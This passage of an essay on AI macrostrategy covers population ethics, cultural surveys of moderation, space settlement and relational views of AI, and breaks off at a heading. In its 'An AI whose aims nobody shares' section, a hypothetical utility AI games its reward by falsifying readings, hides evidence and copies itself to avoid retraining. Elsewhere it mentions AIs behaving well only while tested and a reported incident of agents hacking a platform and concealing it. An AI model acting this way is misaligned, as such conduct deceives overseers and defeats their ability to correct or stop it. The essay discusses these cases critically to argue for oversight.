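A future has 10% of the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's figure must therefore think that a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed typical future in which humanity survives. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse admit that this is not obvious. They add that one can think the gamble is better but still wrong to take, since it would mean gambling with other people's lives. Someone who thinks the gamble is worse, and not just wrong to take, can accept the multiplication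 but must think the typical future is worth more than 10% of the best one.

### How a wonderful world could score badly

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low figure in *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the series. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In this future, wars have ended, animals hardly suffer, and Earth is an unspoiled paradise.

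They then list ways this world could still miss most of its possible value. It might be too small. Its people might own digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values had little influence. They might create blissful machines when friendship and understanding matter too, or pursue friendship and understanding when only bliss matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by noting that many people already have grounds to see the present as a moral catastrophe. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year. Environmentalists see the destruction of nature, and socialists see extreme inequality. Most people throughout history have lived among serious wrongs that few of them noticed, and people in a rich, contented future might too.

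This is one of the few places where macrostrategists make real use of moral disagreement, but that disagreement also casts doubt on the idea of a single best future. A world without abortion and a world without restrictions on it cannot both be best, so Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future separately for each moral view. The 10% is therefore an estimate of how well the future will do by the correct moral view, or by the view a person would hold after ideal reflection.

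One suggestion is that a future's overall value may be the product of its scores on the things that matter, so that one very low score makes the whole low. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five things and 0.03 on a sixth has an average of 0.78, but its scores multiply to about 0.02. Someone who values balance might find this attractive, because extra wealth cannot make up for missing friendship. But the model also gives a low overall score to a future that is merely good enough in every respect, since six scores of 0.8 multiply to only 0.26.

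Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the bliss before his epileptic fits. They doubt that either man meant it literally. Both examples come from European writers who prized intense feeling, and a person who thought calm better than ecstasy would choose different examples.

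### A sure ten billion or a chance of ten trillion

Imagine a choice between two futures. One will certainly contain ten billion people with good lives. The other has a 1% chance of containing ten trillion such people and a 99% chance of containing nobody.

If value grows in proportion to numbers, a one per cent chance of ten trillion is better than a certain ten billion. The expected number is 100 billion, which is ten times as many.

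Now suppose that value has a ceiling of 1, and that a future with N people is worth N/(N + 10 billion). A future with ten billion people is then worth 0.5, and one with ten trillion is worth 0.999. A 1% chance of the larger future is worth about 0.01, so the smaller future, if it is certain, is about fifty times better.

However, a ceiling on value does not always lead to caution. If the formula uses 100 trillion instead of 10 billion, the gamble is the better choice again, because both populations are so far below the ceiling that value still grows almost in proportion to population.

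| Value of N people | Sure ten billion | 1% chance of ten trillion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 billion | 100 billion | Gamble |
| N/(N + 10 billion) | 0.5 | 0.01 | Sure future |
| N/(N + 100 trillion) | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | Gamble |

With formulas of this kind, the answer changes when the constant is about 1.1 trillion. So anyone who opposes the gamble because more is not always better also has to say roughly where the value of extra people levels off.

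MacAskill's priorities can also reverse if value levels off as population grows. Under the formula with 10 billion, a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people is worth 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving and would then reach such a world, making survival certain would add about 0.18 to expected value, while making the future as good as possible would add only about 0.07.

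Moorhouse and MacAskill recognize that treating value as proportional to resources has strange results. It ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Another is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, states it as the claim that for any population of people with very good lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely good. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives the example of a hundred people who each have a happiness of 100, for a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000, but adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 would raise it to 30,000.

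A ceiling on value also has strange results. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain enormous numbers of aliens, humanity's contribution covers such a small part of the curve that the curve is practically straight there, and the gamble is again the better choice. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply only to the difference humanity makes.

Anyone who puts a ceiling on value must also decide how to count suffering. If good and bad things each have their own ceiling, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half its possible value because of one star system's worth of misery. If one instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy galaxies, could become mostly great with the addition of a common-sense utopia around one star. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most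 plausible moral views are demanding about the future. Their objections to ceilings are good, but they mostly concern civilisations of galactic size, and someone who has no formula for valuing 10²² stars can still have good reason to refuse a 99% chance of extinction.

They also consider only views on which, of any two futures, one is better or both are equally good, though they say that they do not consider other views unreasonable. This excludes anyone who thinks that the survival of a people or a sacred place cannot be weighed against a number of happy lives. No curve represents that view, and none of the percentages apply to it.

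A strategist who is unsure which view is right could give equal credence to a moderate tradition and a maximising one and still end up mostly following the maximising one. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person divides their credence equally among three views. A common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on the two views that put a ceiling on value and almost nothing on the one that doesn't, for an average of 0.53. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the gap matters more on the view without a ceiling, so that view gets more influence.

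MacAskill has since become more critical of simply adding up wellbeing. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he objects that this approach would favour filling the universe with copies of whichever life produced the most wellbeing for the resources it used. He proposes that an experience adds less value the more experiences there are like it. He compares possible experiences to the colours on a wheel, each with a light above it. Adding current makes a colour brighter, but by less each time, so lighting a dark part of the wheel adds more value than brightening a part that is already bright. Total value has a ceiling because the wheel is limited in size.

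This partly accommodates people who value many ways of life for their own sake, but it is not a defence of moderation. In MacAskill's preferred version, value grows almost in proportion to numbers until there are a great many near-duplicates, so he could probably still prefer the gamble if the ten trillion people were varied enough. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea of a map on which someone could score experiences, arguing that people discover what is worth caring about by living. A planner who accepted this could still protect variety, but could not calculate how much of it was best.

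### Knowing what is enough

Several old traditions teach people to want less, but not all of them limit how many people there should be.

In what Buddhists regard as his first sermon, the Buddha recommended a middle way between chasing sensual pleasure and tormenting oneself. He also taught that suffering arises from craving, so someone who gets more but craves just as much will go on suffering. Buddhists have another reason to doubt Bostrom's argument, since they traditionally seek release from the cycle of rebirth and so need not see an extra life as a benefit. Yet Buddhist ambitions can also be large, as many Mahayana Buddhists vow to free all living beings, however many there are.

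In the *Analects*, a student asks Confucius to compare two other students, one who goes too far and one who falls short. Confucius answers that going too far is as bad as falling short. He is talking about conduct, not population. Elsewhere, he seems to consider a large population a good start. When he remarks on how many people live in the state of Wei, a companion asks what more one could do for them, and he says to make them prosperous and then teach them.

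The *Daodejing*, a founding text of Daoism, warns that no misfortune is greater than not knowing what is enough. It also describes a small ideal country with few people, who own boats and carriages but do not travel in them. They can hear the roosters and dogs of the neighbouring country, yet they grow old and die without visiting it. This comes closer to rejecting Bostrom's vision, because it limits the community as well as each person's desires. A galaxy could in principle hold billions of such countries, but their people would not build the ships needed to settle it.

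Aristotle taught that each virtue of character lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. He did not think a person could have too much virtue, but he did think a person could have too much wealth, because wealth is a tool and a tool has a proper size. He also thought a city should be large enough to support itself but small enough for its citizens to know one another's characters. Since a founder of Western philosophy argued for these limits, it makes little sense to call moderation Eastern.

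These texts give reasons to doubt that more is always better, but the *Daodejing* and Aristotle limit the size of a community, not the number of communities. The texts are also weak evidence of what people want today, which surveys can measure better.

### How much people want for themselves

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants also chose an ideal IQ and an ideal lifespan, with and without a pill that gave eternal youth.

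The researchers expected more moderate answers in cultures they called holistic, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Daoism. They reasoned that people there tend to think that good and bad experiences depend on each other, that everything changes, and that the self is part of a web of relationships. Someone who thinks this way may consider a life of unbroken happiness impossible or selfish.

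The first study had 2,392 participants in nine places. In the four holistic places (China, Hong Kong, India and Japan), the average ideal for oneself was 74.4, compared with 80.0 in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The difference was consistent but small, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. Moderation was common in both groups. Fewer than one person in ten wanted maximum happiness, and only 29.3% wanted to live forever, even with eternal youth. Given eternal youth, the median choice of lifespan was 100 years in the holistic places and 150 in the others.

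A second study covered 27 countries and found a similar gap. Hornsey and colleagues report 6,239 participants in their abstract, but they analysed 5,650 after excluding people who failed an attention check or lived elsewhere. Two Asian countries, the mostly Christian Philippines and mostly Muslim Indonesia, had the third and fourth highest ideals. This counts against the idea that Asians in general want less, and against the suspicion that they merely avoid the ends of a scale.

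Participants also rated an ideal society on nine things, including freedom, equality of opportunity, national security and technological advance. The difference between the groups was not reliable. In the first study, their averages were 71.2 and 72.6. In the second, people outside the holistic cultures wanted more freedom and creativity in society, but the other seven ratings, including technological advance, showed no clear difference. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may have found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life.

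This is good evidence that people seldom want the maximum of everything, but poor evidence about whether ten trillion people would be better than ten billion. People's ideals for themselves are about the contents of one life, while the gamble is about how to add lives together. Someone who wants to live to 100 may think that a world with twice as many people who live to 100 would be twice as good, and someone who wants to live forever may not care whether anyone else is ever born.

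Moderate ideals also do not show that people reject pursuing what is best. Someone who chooses a happiness of 75 presumably thinks that a life with some sadness is better than one without any. A utilitarian who agreed would try to create as many lives at 75 as possible. People may also accept a limit for themselves that they would not impose on others, as when someone lives simply but gives money to a hospital.

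The survey does raise a problem for Moorhouse and MacAskill's expectation that the best possible lives would be far better than merely good ones. They imagine minds that could have more intense experiences than any human, but if many people think a life can have too much pleasure, they may not consider such minds better off. To learn how people add up the value of different lives, researchers would have to question them directly, for example by asking people in many countries to choose between a future with ten billion people and a chance of one with ten trillion.

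### Is maximising happiness WEIRD?

A larger analysis links high ideal levels of life satisfaction with WEIRD societies. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) combined two surveys with 19,986 participants in 66 countries. Participants rated how strongly an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements about being satisfied with life.

People's ideal level of life satisfaction was higher in countries that were more individualist, educated, technologically advanced, rich and democratic. Its correlation with a combined measure of these traits was 0.56, and 0.51 after controlling for people's actual satisfaction. In the newer survey, 86% of participants in Germany and 84% in Iceland thought the ideal person would be at least very happy. In Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, 70% or more chose a lower level of happiness.

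In the newer survey, 97% of participants wanted the ideal person to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. Krys and colleagues argue that meaning, harmony and spirituality can be part of a good life in their own right, not only as sources of happiness. They give the examples of the Muslim emphasis on following the right path and African traditions that value harmony with other people.

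Ignoring how satisfied people think a person ought to be can lead to bad policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told the Japanese government to address students' low satisfaction with life. The students had scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody had asked them what level they thought was right.

Krys and colleagues acknowledge that the question about an ideal person is ambiguous, because participants might have described what they would like to be or what they thought they ought to be. The standard questionnaire also includes the statement that the person would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. An ideal person might disagree out of modesty, or out of a desire to improve, which Krys and colleagues describe as an important value in Japan.

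The results also seem to conflict with those of Hornsey and colleagues. In their second study, Germany's average ideal was 72.2, well below China's 78.7, and the highest averages came from Mexico and Brazil. Hornsey and colleagues found that a country's individualism did not predict how much its people wanted for themselves, whereas Krys and colleagues found that it did predict the ideal level of satisfaction. The studies measured different things, so both may be right, but if they are, a simple contrast between a greedy West and a moderate East is wrong.

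Krys and colleagues also suggest that people in north-western Europe were free to aim for happiness because the Gulf Stream gave them mild winters and they historically faced fewer diseases and disasters. This explanation is speculative, since countries with mild climates have much else in common. If it were true, a future of great abundance might lead many more people to want as much happiness as they could get.

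The study is a stronger objection to some goals in AI macrostrategy than to others. It would be a mistake to have powerful AI systems maximize everyone's reported satisfaction, but MacAskill does not propose this, and he lists the wrong theory of wellbeing among the ways to ruin a future. Bostrom's argument would also hold, because he allows wellbeing to include whatever makes a life good. One could still count the good lives in Bhutan, though an honest count would have to use Bhutanese ideas about what makes a life good.

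### Settling empty space

The question of whether more is always better matters most in space, because most possible people would live there. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. If value levels off as it does in the formula with 10 billion, people could leave nearly all those galaxies alone and lose almost no value.

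Some people think it would be wrong to use the resources of space at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who might want to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve, and people who fear that space settlement would mostly spread suffering. The review *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* accuses MacAskill of wanting to plunder the cosmos, and connects this with the attempt to master nature that has damaged the Earth.

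Indigenous objections are more specific. In January 2024 an American company launched a Moon lander carrying human ashes. Buu Nygren, the president of the Navajo Nation, had asked for a delay because the Moon is sacred to the Navajo and many other peoples. After a similar flight in the 1990s, NASA had apologised and promised to consult them in future. The lander failed and never reached the Moon. In northern Australia, Yolŋu writers and their colleagues, who publish as Bawaka Country, have objected to plans to colonise space. For the Yolŋu, the sky is part of Country, a living place to which they have obligations and through which the dead travel.

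The obvious reply, as with the comparison to Columbus, is that settlers on a lifeless planet would dispossess nobody. This assumes the planet is lifeless, and people have wrongly treated places as empty before, as British colonists did when they treated Australia as land that belonged to no one. But telescopes and probes can look for life on Mars, and finding none would be better evidence than the colonists had.

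The reply does not answer Nygren, who never claimed that anyone lived on the Moon. People can desecrate a grave or a mountain without displacing anyone. A macrostrategist might offer to leave alone the Moon, and even everything visible to the naked eye, because on Bostrom's way of counting this would give up a negligible share of the total. That might satisfy some objectors, but not those who want most of the cosmos left untouched. Leaving even half the galaxies alone would lose half the possible value for anyone who values resources in proportion to their amount. Some writers would divide the cosmos among value systems, but a person who thinks all settlement is wrong would still object to the settlement of everyone else's share.

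Space settlement could also deprive people on Earth of resources they might otherwise have shared. If the first to arrive could claim whatever they reached, a few companies or governments might end up owning nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a period of very fast industrial growth could cause this within years or decades, and that latecomers might never be able to reverse it. They do not think equal shares would please everyone. Still, a farmer in Malawi has a stronger complaint if she gets no share and no say than if she merely dislikes how others use theirs.

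Even if we accept every step of Bostrom's argument, waiting to ask her would sacrifice very little. By his figures, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one in a million. But whoever starts first may be able to keep what they take, so nobody can safely wait unless their rivals agree to wait too.

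## Agency, control and relations with AI

An agreement to wait before settling space would bind governments and companies, since they own the rockets. A farmer in Malawi could only hope that one of them would speak for her. Macrostrategists usually picture the future as a set of decisions by actors like these, and the picture contains three assumptions about agency:

- The agents who matter are individuals, states or firms.
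- Acting well means controlling outcomes.
- AI is either a tool that people control or a rival that escapes them.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. Someone who sees AI as a mere tool may still doubt that anyone can control how it changes society, much as nobody controlled how cars changed cities.

The assumption about agents is reasonable as a forecast. A few companies own most of the computing power, which is why *AI 2027* has so few actors. But the assumption leaves out agents that many people recognise as having a stake in the future, such as clans, ancestors and rivers. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians to speak for it, one appointed by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

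AI companies openly say they want to control AI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists as a danger to watch for a model that can undermine human control, for instance by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that the company wants any superintelligence to be subordinate and to keep people "at the top of the food chain". Everything in a food chain eats or is eaten, so the metaphor leaves no room for an AI that is neither a tool nor a rival.

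Critics of AI companies often want control too. Bąk (2025), in *The Moral Lighthouse*, objects to a powerful few building the future for everyone else, and recommends that policymakers learn from Malaysian, Māori and other traditions. But his objection is to who holds control, since he also wants policy to act as "a steering wheel" and warns that "we risk relinquishing control".

### Ubuntu and the making of a person

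Some traditions offer a deeper challenge, because their adherents do not see a person as a separate individual who acts on the world. Bąk mentions ubuntu, an African ethic according to which nobody can flourish apart from a community, as expressed in the Zulu saying "a person is a person through other people". African philosophers disagree about how literally to take such ideas.

In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that a community turns a human being into a person over years. In his view, a baby is human but hardly a person yet. It becomes one by going through rites, taking on duties and carrying them out, and some people never become persons. He pointed out that English speakers may call a baby "it", but not an adult. He thought ancestors remained persons for as long as their descendants remembered them.

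Kwame Gyekye, who also disputed Mbiti's account of African time, thought Menkiti had exaggerated. He agreed that people are social by nature and owe a great deal to others, but argued that they can also reason, judge and choose, so they can criticise their community and sometimes change it. He cited an Akan proverb that all people are children of God and nobody is a child of the earth, which implies that each person has worth that no community gave them. Gyekye called his position moderate communitarianism. Bernard Matolino, a philosopher in South Africa, replied that it was hardly more moderate than Menkiti's, because Gyekye also put duties to the community ahead of individual rights.

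If communities make persons, a community could perhaps make a machine a person by giving it duties and a place in the community's rites. Menkiti would probably have objected. He opposed talk of animal rights because he thought that persons need a capacity for moral sense, and that looser language would blur the idea of a person. Gyekye's emphasis on reason and choice might seem to make it easier for a clever machine to count as a person, but he also regards persons as children of God, and it would be odd to describe a machine that way.

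The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that AI developers inherited a Western idea that reason makes someone a person, which Europeans had long used to deny full standing to women and colonised peoples. In his view, a machine can reason well and still dehumanise people, for example by sorting them using data from an unjust past or by helping a few companies gather wealth and power. He would judge a system by how it affects relationships between people.

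That is a good reason to object to a lending program that shuts poor neighbourhoods out of credit. Mhlambi's history is less convincing, because Western thought also contains many relational ideas. Bąk, for example, compares *kesejahteraan*, a Malaysian ideal of shared well-being, with the common good in Catholic teaching and with the Swedish doctrine that politics should make the country a good home for everyone in it.

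### Confucian roles

Confucian role ethics also treats relationships as part of the person, but focuses more on the different duties each one brings. Its best-known advocates are the American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont. Rosemont held that people live their roles as daughter, teacher or neighbour rather than playing them as an actor would, and that once all of a person's roles have been described, there is no separate self left to describe. On this view, acting well means being a good daughter to a particular mother or a good teacher to particular students.

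Other scholars doubt that the ancient texts mean this. Many read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, for whom people already have a character when they take on their roles. They can point to his follower Mencius, who observed that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to please its parents. The observer need not have any role in the child's life.

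Mencius also thought that people could lose a role by behaving badly enough. A king once asked him whether a subject may kill his ruler, as had happened to the tyrant Zhou. Mencius answered that he had heard of the killing of a mere fellow called Zhou, but not of the killing of a ruler.

Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler apply this tradition to machines in *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023). They worry that giving robots rights would make robots and humans potential opponents. They would rather give robots a role in rites, which for Confucians are the customs and ceremonies through which people live and work together. A robot with such a role would have duties to the people around it, and those people would have some responsibility for treating it properly.

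### Machines as relatives

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018) is more radical. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether AI could join a circle of relatives that already includes animals, rivers and stones. They hoped people would treat machines with respect and expect something in return, and not enslave them.

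"Making Kin with the Machines" presents Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota views separately rather than as one Indigenous theory. The Hawaiian section plays on *ʻāina*, a word for land as what feeds people, to suggest that people should treat AI as they would anything that nourishes them. The Cree section begins with kinship and its obligations, and the Lakota section with stones, which can be ancestors and can speak. Computers contain metals and minerals, so on this view the question of how to treat an AI includes how people treated the ground those materials came from.

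Some related ideas have entered government policy. Bąk reports that New Zealand has made Māori principles of guardianship and care part of its data ethics strategy. One is *whakapapa*, which he explains as the idea that all data has a genealogy. On that view, an AI that learned to speak from recordings of Māori elders would already be related to them.

The essay has only four writers, so it is not evidence of how many Cree or Lakota people would accept a machine as kin, and some might find the idea offensive. It does show that a person can doubt that AI must be a tool or a rival without being naive about AI, since kinship in these traditions is demanding and relatives can behave very badly.

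### What Chinese and American participants wanted

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's views of the self affect what they want from AI. Psychologists distinguish an independent view of the self, in which a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them, from an interdependent view, in which the two are closely connected.

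In a pilot study, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people chose among seven pictures, in which arrows of different sizes connected a person and their environment. The pictures were scored from 1 (the environment should strongly influence the person) to 7 (the person should strongly influence the environment). The average score was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants. Group membership accounted for about 7% of the variation in individual scores.

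The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that managed a home or one that monitored endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs. Ge and colleagues combined these choices into a score from 1 to 2 for the AI's "capacities to influence".

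| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation explained by group (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |
| Chose an AI with emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% | |
| Chose an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% | |
| Chose an AI that sets the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% | |

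The groups differed least about control, the issue that matters most to macrostrategists. Chinese participants rated control almost as highly as connection, and well above the midpoint of the scale. They differed from European Americans mainly in also wanting connection. African Americans wanted about as much control as European Americans but more connection, so the difference is not simply between two countries.

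About half the Chinese participants preferred an AI that sets the terms, but none of the six imaginary systems deceived anyone or resisted being switched off. Someone might want an AI to set the terms and still want to be able to switch it off, just as they might want a tutor to set the pace of lessons and still want to be able to dismiss the tutor.

The samples were small, and the Chinese participants were younger, more often men and had higher incomes relative to others in their country. The groups still wanted different things after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, relative income and familiarity with AI. More seriously, they measured views of the self only in the pilot study, which had different participants. The main study therefore doesn't show that views of the self explain why the groups' preferences differed.

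A later study of chatbots by Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2025) also found that East Asian participants were more open than North Americans to social contact with machines. This is consistent with the result about connection, but the study was not a replication and did not test the result about control. A survey of general optimism about AI would not test it either. A better test would describe an AI system that hides its mistakes, then ask people in many countries who should be able to stop it.

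### An AI whose aims nobody shares

Suppose a country puts an AI system in charge of its electricity and water. Engineers rewarded it in training for reports of a reliable supply, so it learned to aim for good reports. The system falsifies meter readings because this is easier than mending pipes and produces better reports. To avoid retraining, it also hides the evidence and copies itself to other computers. Nobody in the country wants this, whatever they believe about persons.

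A person who behaved like this would face reproach, then shame, and finally exclusion. These punishments work because people need one another and care what others think of them. The system, by contrast, needs electricity and computers, and it already controls the electricity. Its neighbours could rightly call it a bad relative, but they would still lose their water supply.

Defenders of a relational view might answer that the system went wrong because its makers treated it as a tool. Ge and colleagues cite work by Thomas Doctor and others, who draw on Buddhist ideas to describe care as what drives intelligence. Care would certainly be a better aim than good reports, but engineers would still face the alignment problem of how to train a system to care and how to tell real care from a convincing imitation.

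Others would try to bargain with the system. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that when an AI has no rights and expects people to switch it off, each side may do best by striking first. If AI systems could own property and make binding contracts, both sides might gain more from trade than from a fight. This argument comes from game theory and commercial law, so people can reject the choice between AI as tool and AI as rival without believing in kinship with it. But the argument works only while the AI gains from trading with people, and a system that could run power stations without human help might gain little.

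So the danger remains on a relational view. The view mostly adds an account of what people owe one another before and after something goes wrong. The farmers who depend on the water have a relationship with the officials who installed the system. A Confucian would say those officials have duties they cannot hand over to a machine, just as parents remain responsible for their children after hiring a nanny. The farmers want to know whether the ministry will be accountable to them as well as whether the system will obey it, though an engineer may ask only the second question.

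In Menkiti's account of how people become persons, communities give young people more duties as they prove able to carry them out. Operators could build trust in an AI in a similar way, letting it first recommend repairs, then order parts, and only much later run a dam. The comparison is imperfect because elders can watch a child for twenty years, and young children are bad at deceiving adults. An AI that can detect that it is being tested might behave well only until the test ends. Operators would therefore need ways to inspect it that do not depend on its good behaviour.

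According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called this a "warning shot" and said AI companies should work together to make sure they have control. Someone who thinks first about relationships would also ask what OpenAI owed Hugging Face and how it should make amends.

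Thinking of AI as family could make people less safe if they became reluctant to switch it off. But people do restrain relatives they love. A family may take the car keys from a grandfather with dementia, partly to protect strangers and partly because they are responsible for looking after him.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and the standing of machines

American companies that want control over AI disagree about whether they owe it anything. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which will guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). BNN Bloomberg reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. Microsoft calls its AI "not conscious" and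 rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

Suleyman, in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, argues that protecting and improving human welfare should be the sole objective of AI systems. He opposes legal personhood for them and wants to keep them out of elections. In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, he warns that attention to "model welfare" will worsen delusions and dependence, and that people who think AI can suffer may demand legal protection for it. These worries are about what people will believe, and they would apply even if some AI systems were conscious.

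Anthropic, by contrast, describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about whether its model Claude can develop sentience or moral status, according to BNN Bloomberg's report on the constitution the company wrote for Claude. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* explains that the ban covers only extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or the testing of models.

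People can support a ban on cruelty to AI without thinking that AI is conscious. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it made people crueller to one another, and a Confucian might say something similar about any habitual behaviour. Suleyman's concerns about human welfare could therefore even be a reason to discourage cruelty to machines, as long as nobody presented the rule as proof that machines suffer.

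Concern for an AI's welfare also doesn't rule out controlling it. Anthropic announced the rule about abuse in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), together with new controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions on its own. The month before, its chief executive, Amodei, had called for the industry to pace AI's development for safety's sake. The two companies disagree far more about what people owe AI than about whether AI needs human control.

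Both companies also wrote their own rules about how people and machines should treat each other. Microsoft gave the public only six weeks to comment on its draft. Menkiti would have found this a strange way to decide whether something is a person, since he thought communities did so over many years of shared life. Others may welcome the implication that a company cannot make its product a person by declaring it one.

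### Who may stop the system

Preventing AI from escaping human control does not require an individualist view of persons. Villagers who hold Menkiti's communal view of persons would need to be able to stop an AI-run water system, and to know if it was misleading them, as much as any libertarian would. They could meet these needs without believing that humans should always rank above machines or that an AI could never deserve good treatment.

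Obedience is harder to justify. In the Confucian tradition, a good minister warns a ruler who is about to do wrong. An AI modelled on such a minister might refuse to help rig an election and explain why, but would let people shut it down. Microsoft's definition of lost control groups directing, modifying and shutting down a model, but people could give up some power to direct a model and keep the power to shut it down.

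The model has dangers, because Mencius thought some ministers could do more than refuse. If a ruler ignored repeated warnings about serious faults, ministers from the royal family could depose him, while other ministers should leave. Under these rules, making an AI part of the family would give it more power over its ruler. Even if it were right to depose a tyrant, people might be unable to correct it when it was later wrong. The safer model is therefore the minister from another family, who can object and refuse but must not take over.

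The need for an off switch does not mean that a company or ministry should hold it alone. If a ministry has perfect control of the AI that runs the water system, it can divert a village's water to a factory. An exit right, the protected freedom to leave, would not help much if the villagers had nowhere else to get water. They need a say in how the system runs, perhaps through guardians like those of the Whanganui River. But a system that can copy itself in minutes could do so before the villagers had time to meet, so they and the engineers would have to agree in advance on when the engineers may shut it down without asking.

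## Catastrophe, survival and duties to future generations

AI macrostrategists hope that people with very different views can agree to prevent a global catastrophe, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. On a smaller scale, villagers and engineers who disagree about what a machine is could still agree to shut it down before it poisoned the water. But macrostrategists usually define existential risk to include more than extinction, and people may agree much less about the other outcomes it covers.

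### Extinction and lost potential

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and refined the definition in 2013. The later version covers any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early or permanently lose most of its "potential for desirable future development". He described four forms this could take. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. It could survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation collapsed or stopped advancing. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. Finally, it could reach maturity but ruin its prospects before making full use of what it had achieved.

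Judging whether humanity has lost its potential, unlike checking whether it has died out, requires deciding which futures would have been desirable. A historian could know every fact about Grba's fair society that never makes another major technological advance, and still not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Bostrom's definition implies that it had, although the people living there might not think so.

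Even the part about extinction is not simple, because intelligent life from Earth need not be human. In one ending of *AI 2027*, machines kill everyone and then spread through the solar system. These machines are intelligent and come from Earth, so on a literal reading such life has not gone extinct, and the catastrophe is the loss of a better future. Saying that the machines' future is worse requires a theory of value, but almost anyone would call the killing a catastrophe without consulting one.

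Later definitions mention no particular goal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means all the futures open to it. Others define it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. These definitions allow many views about what is valuable, but nobody can use them to identify a risk without choosing one of those views.

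### Cremer and Kemp's proposal

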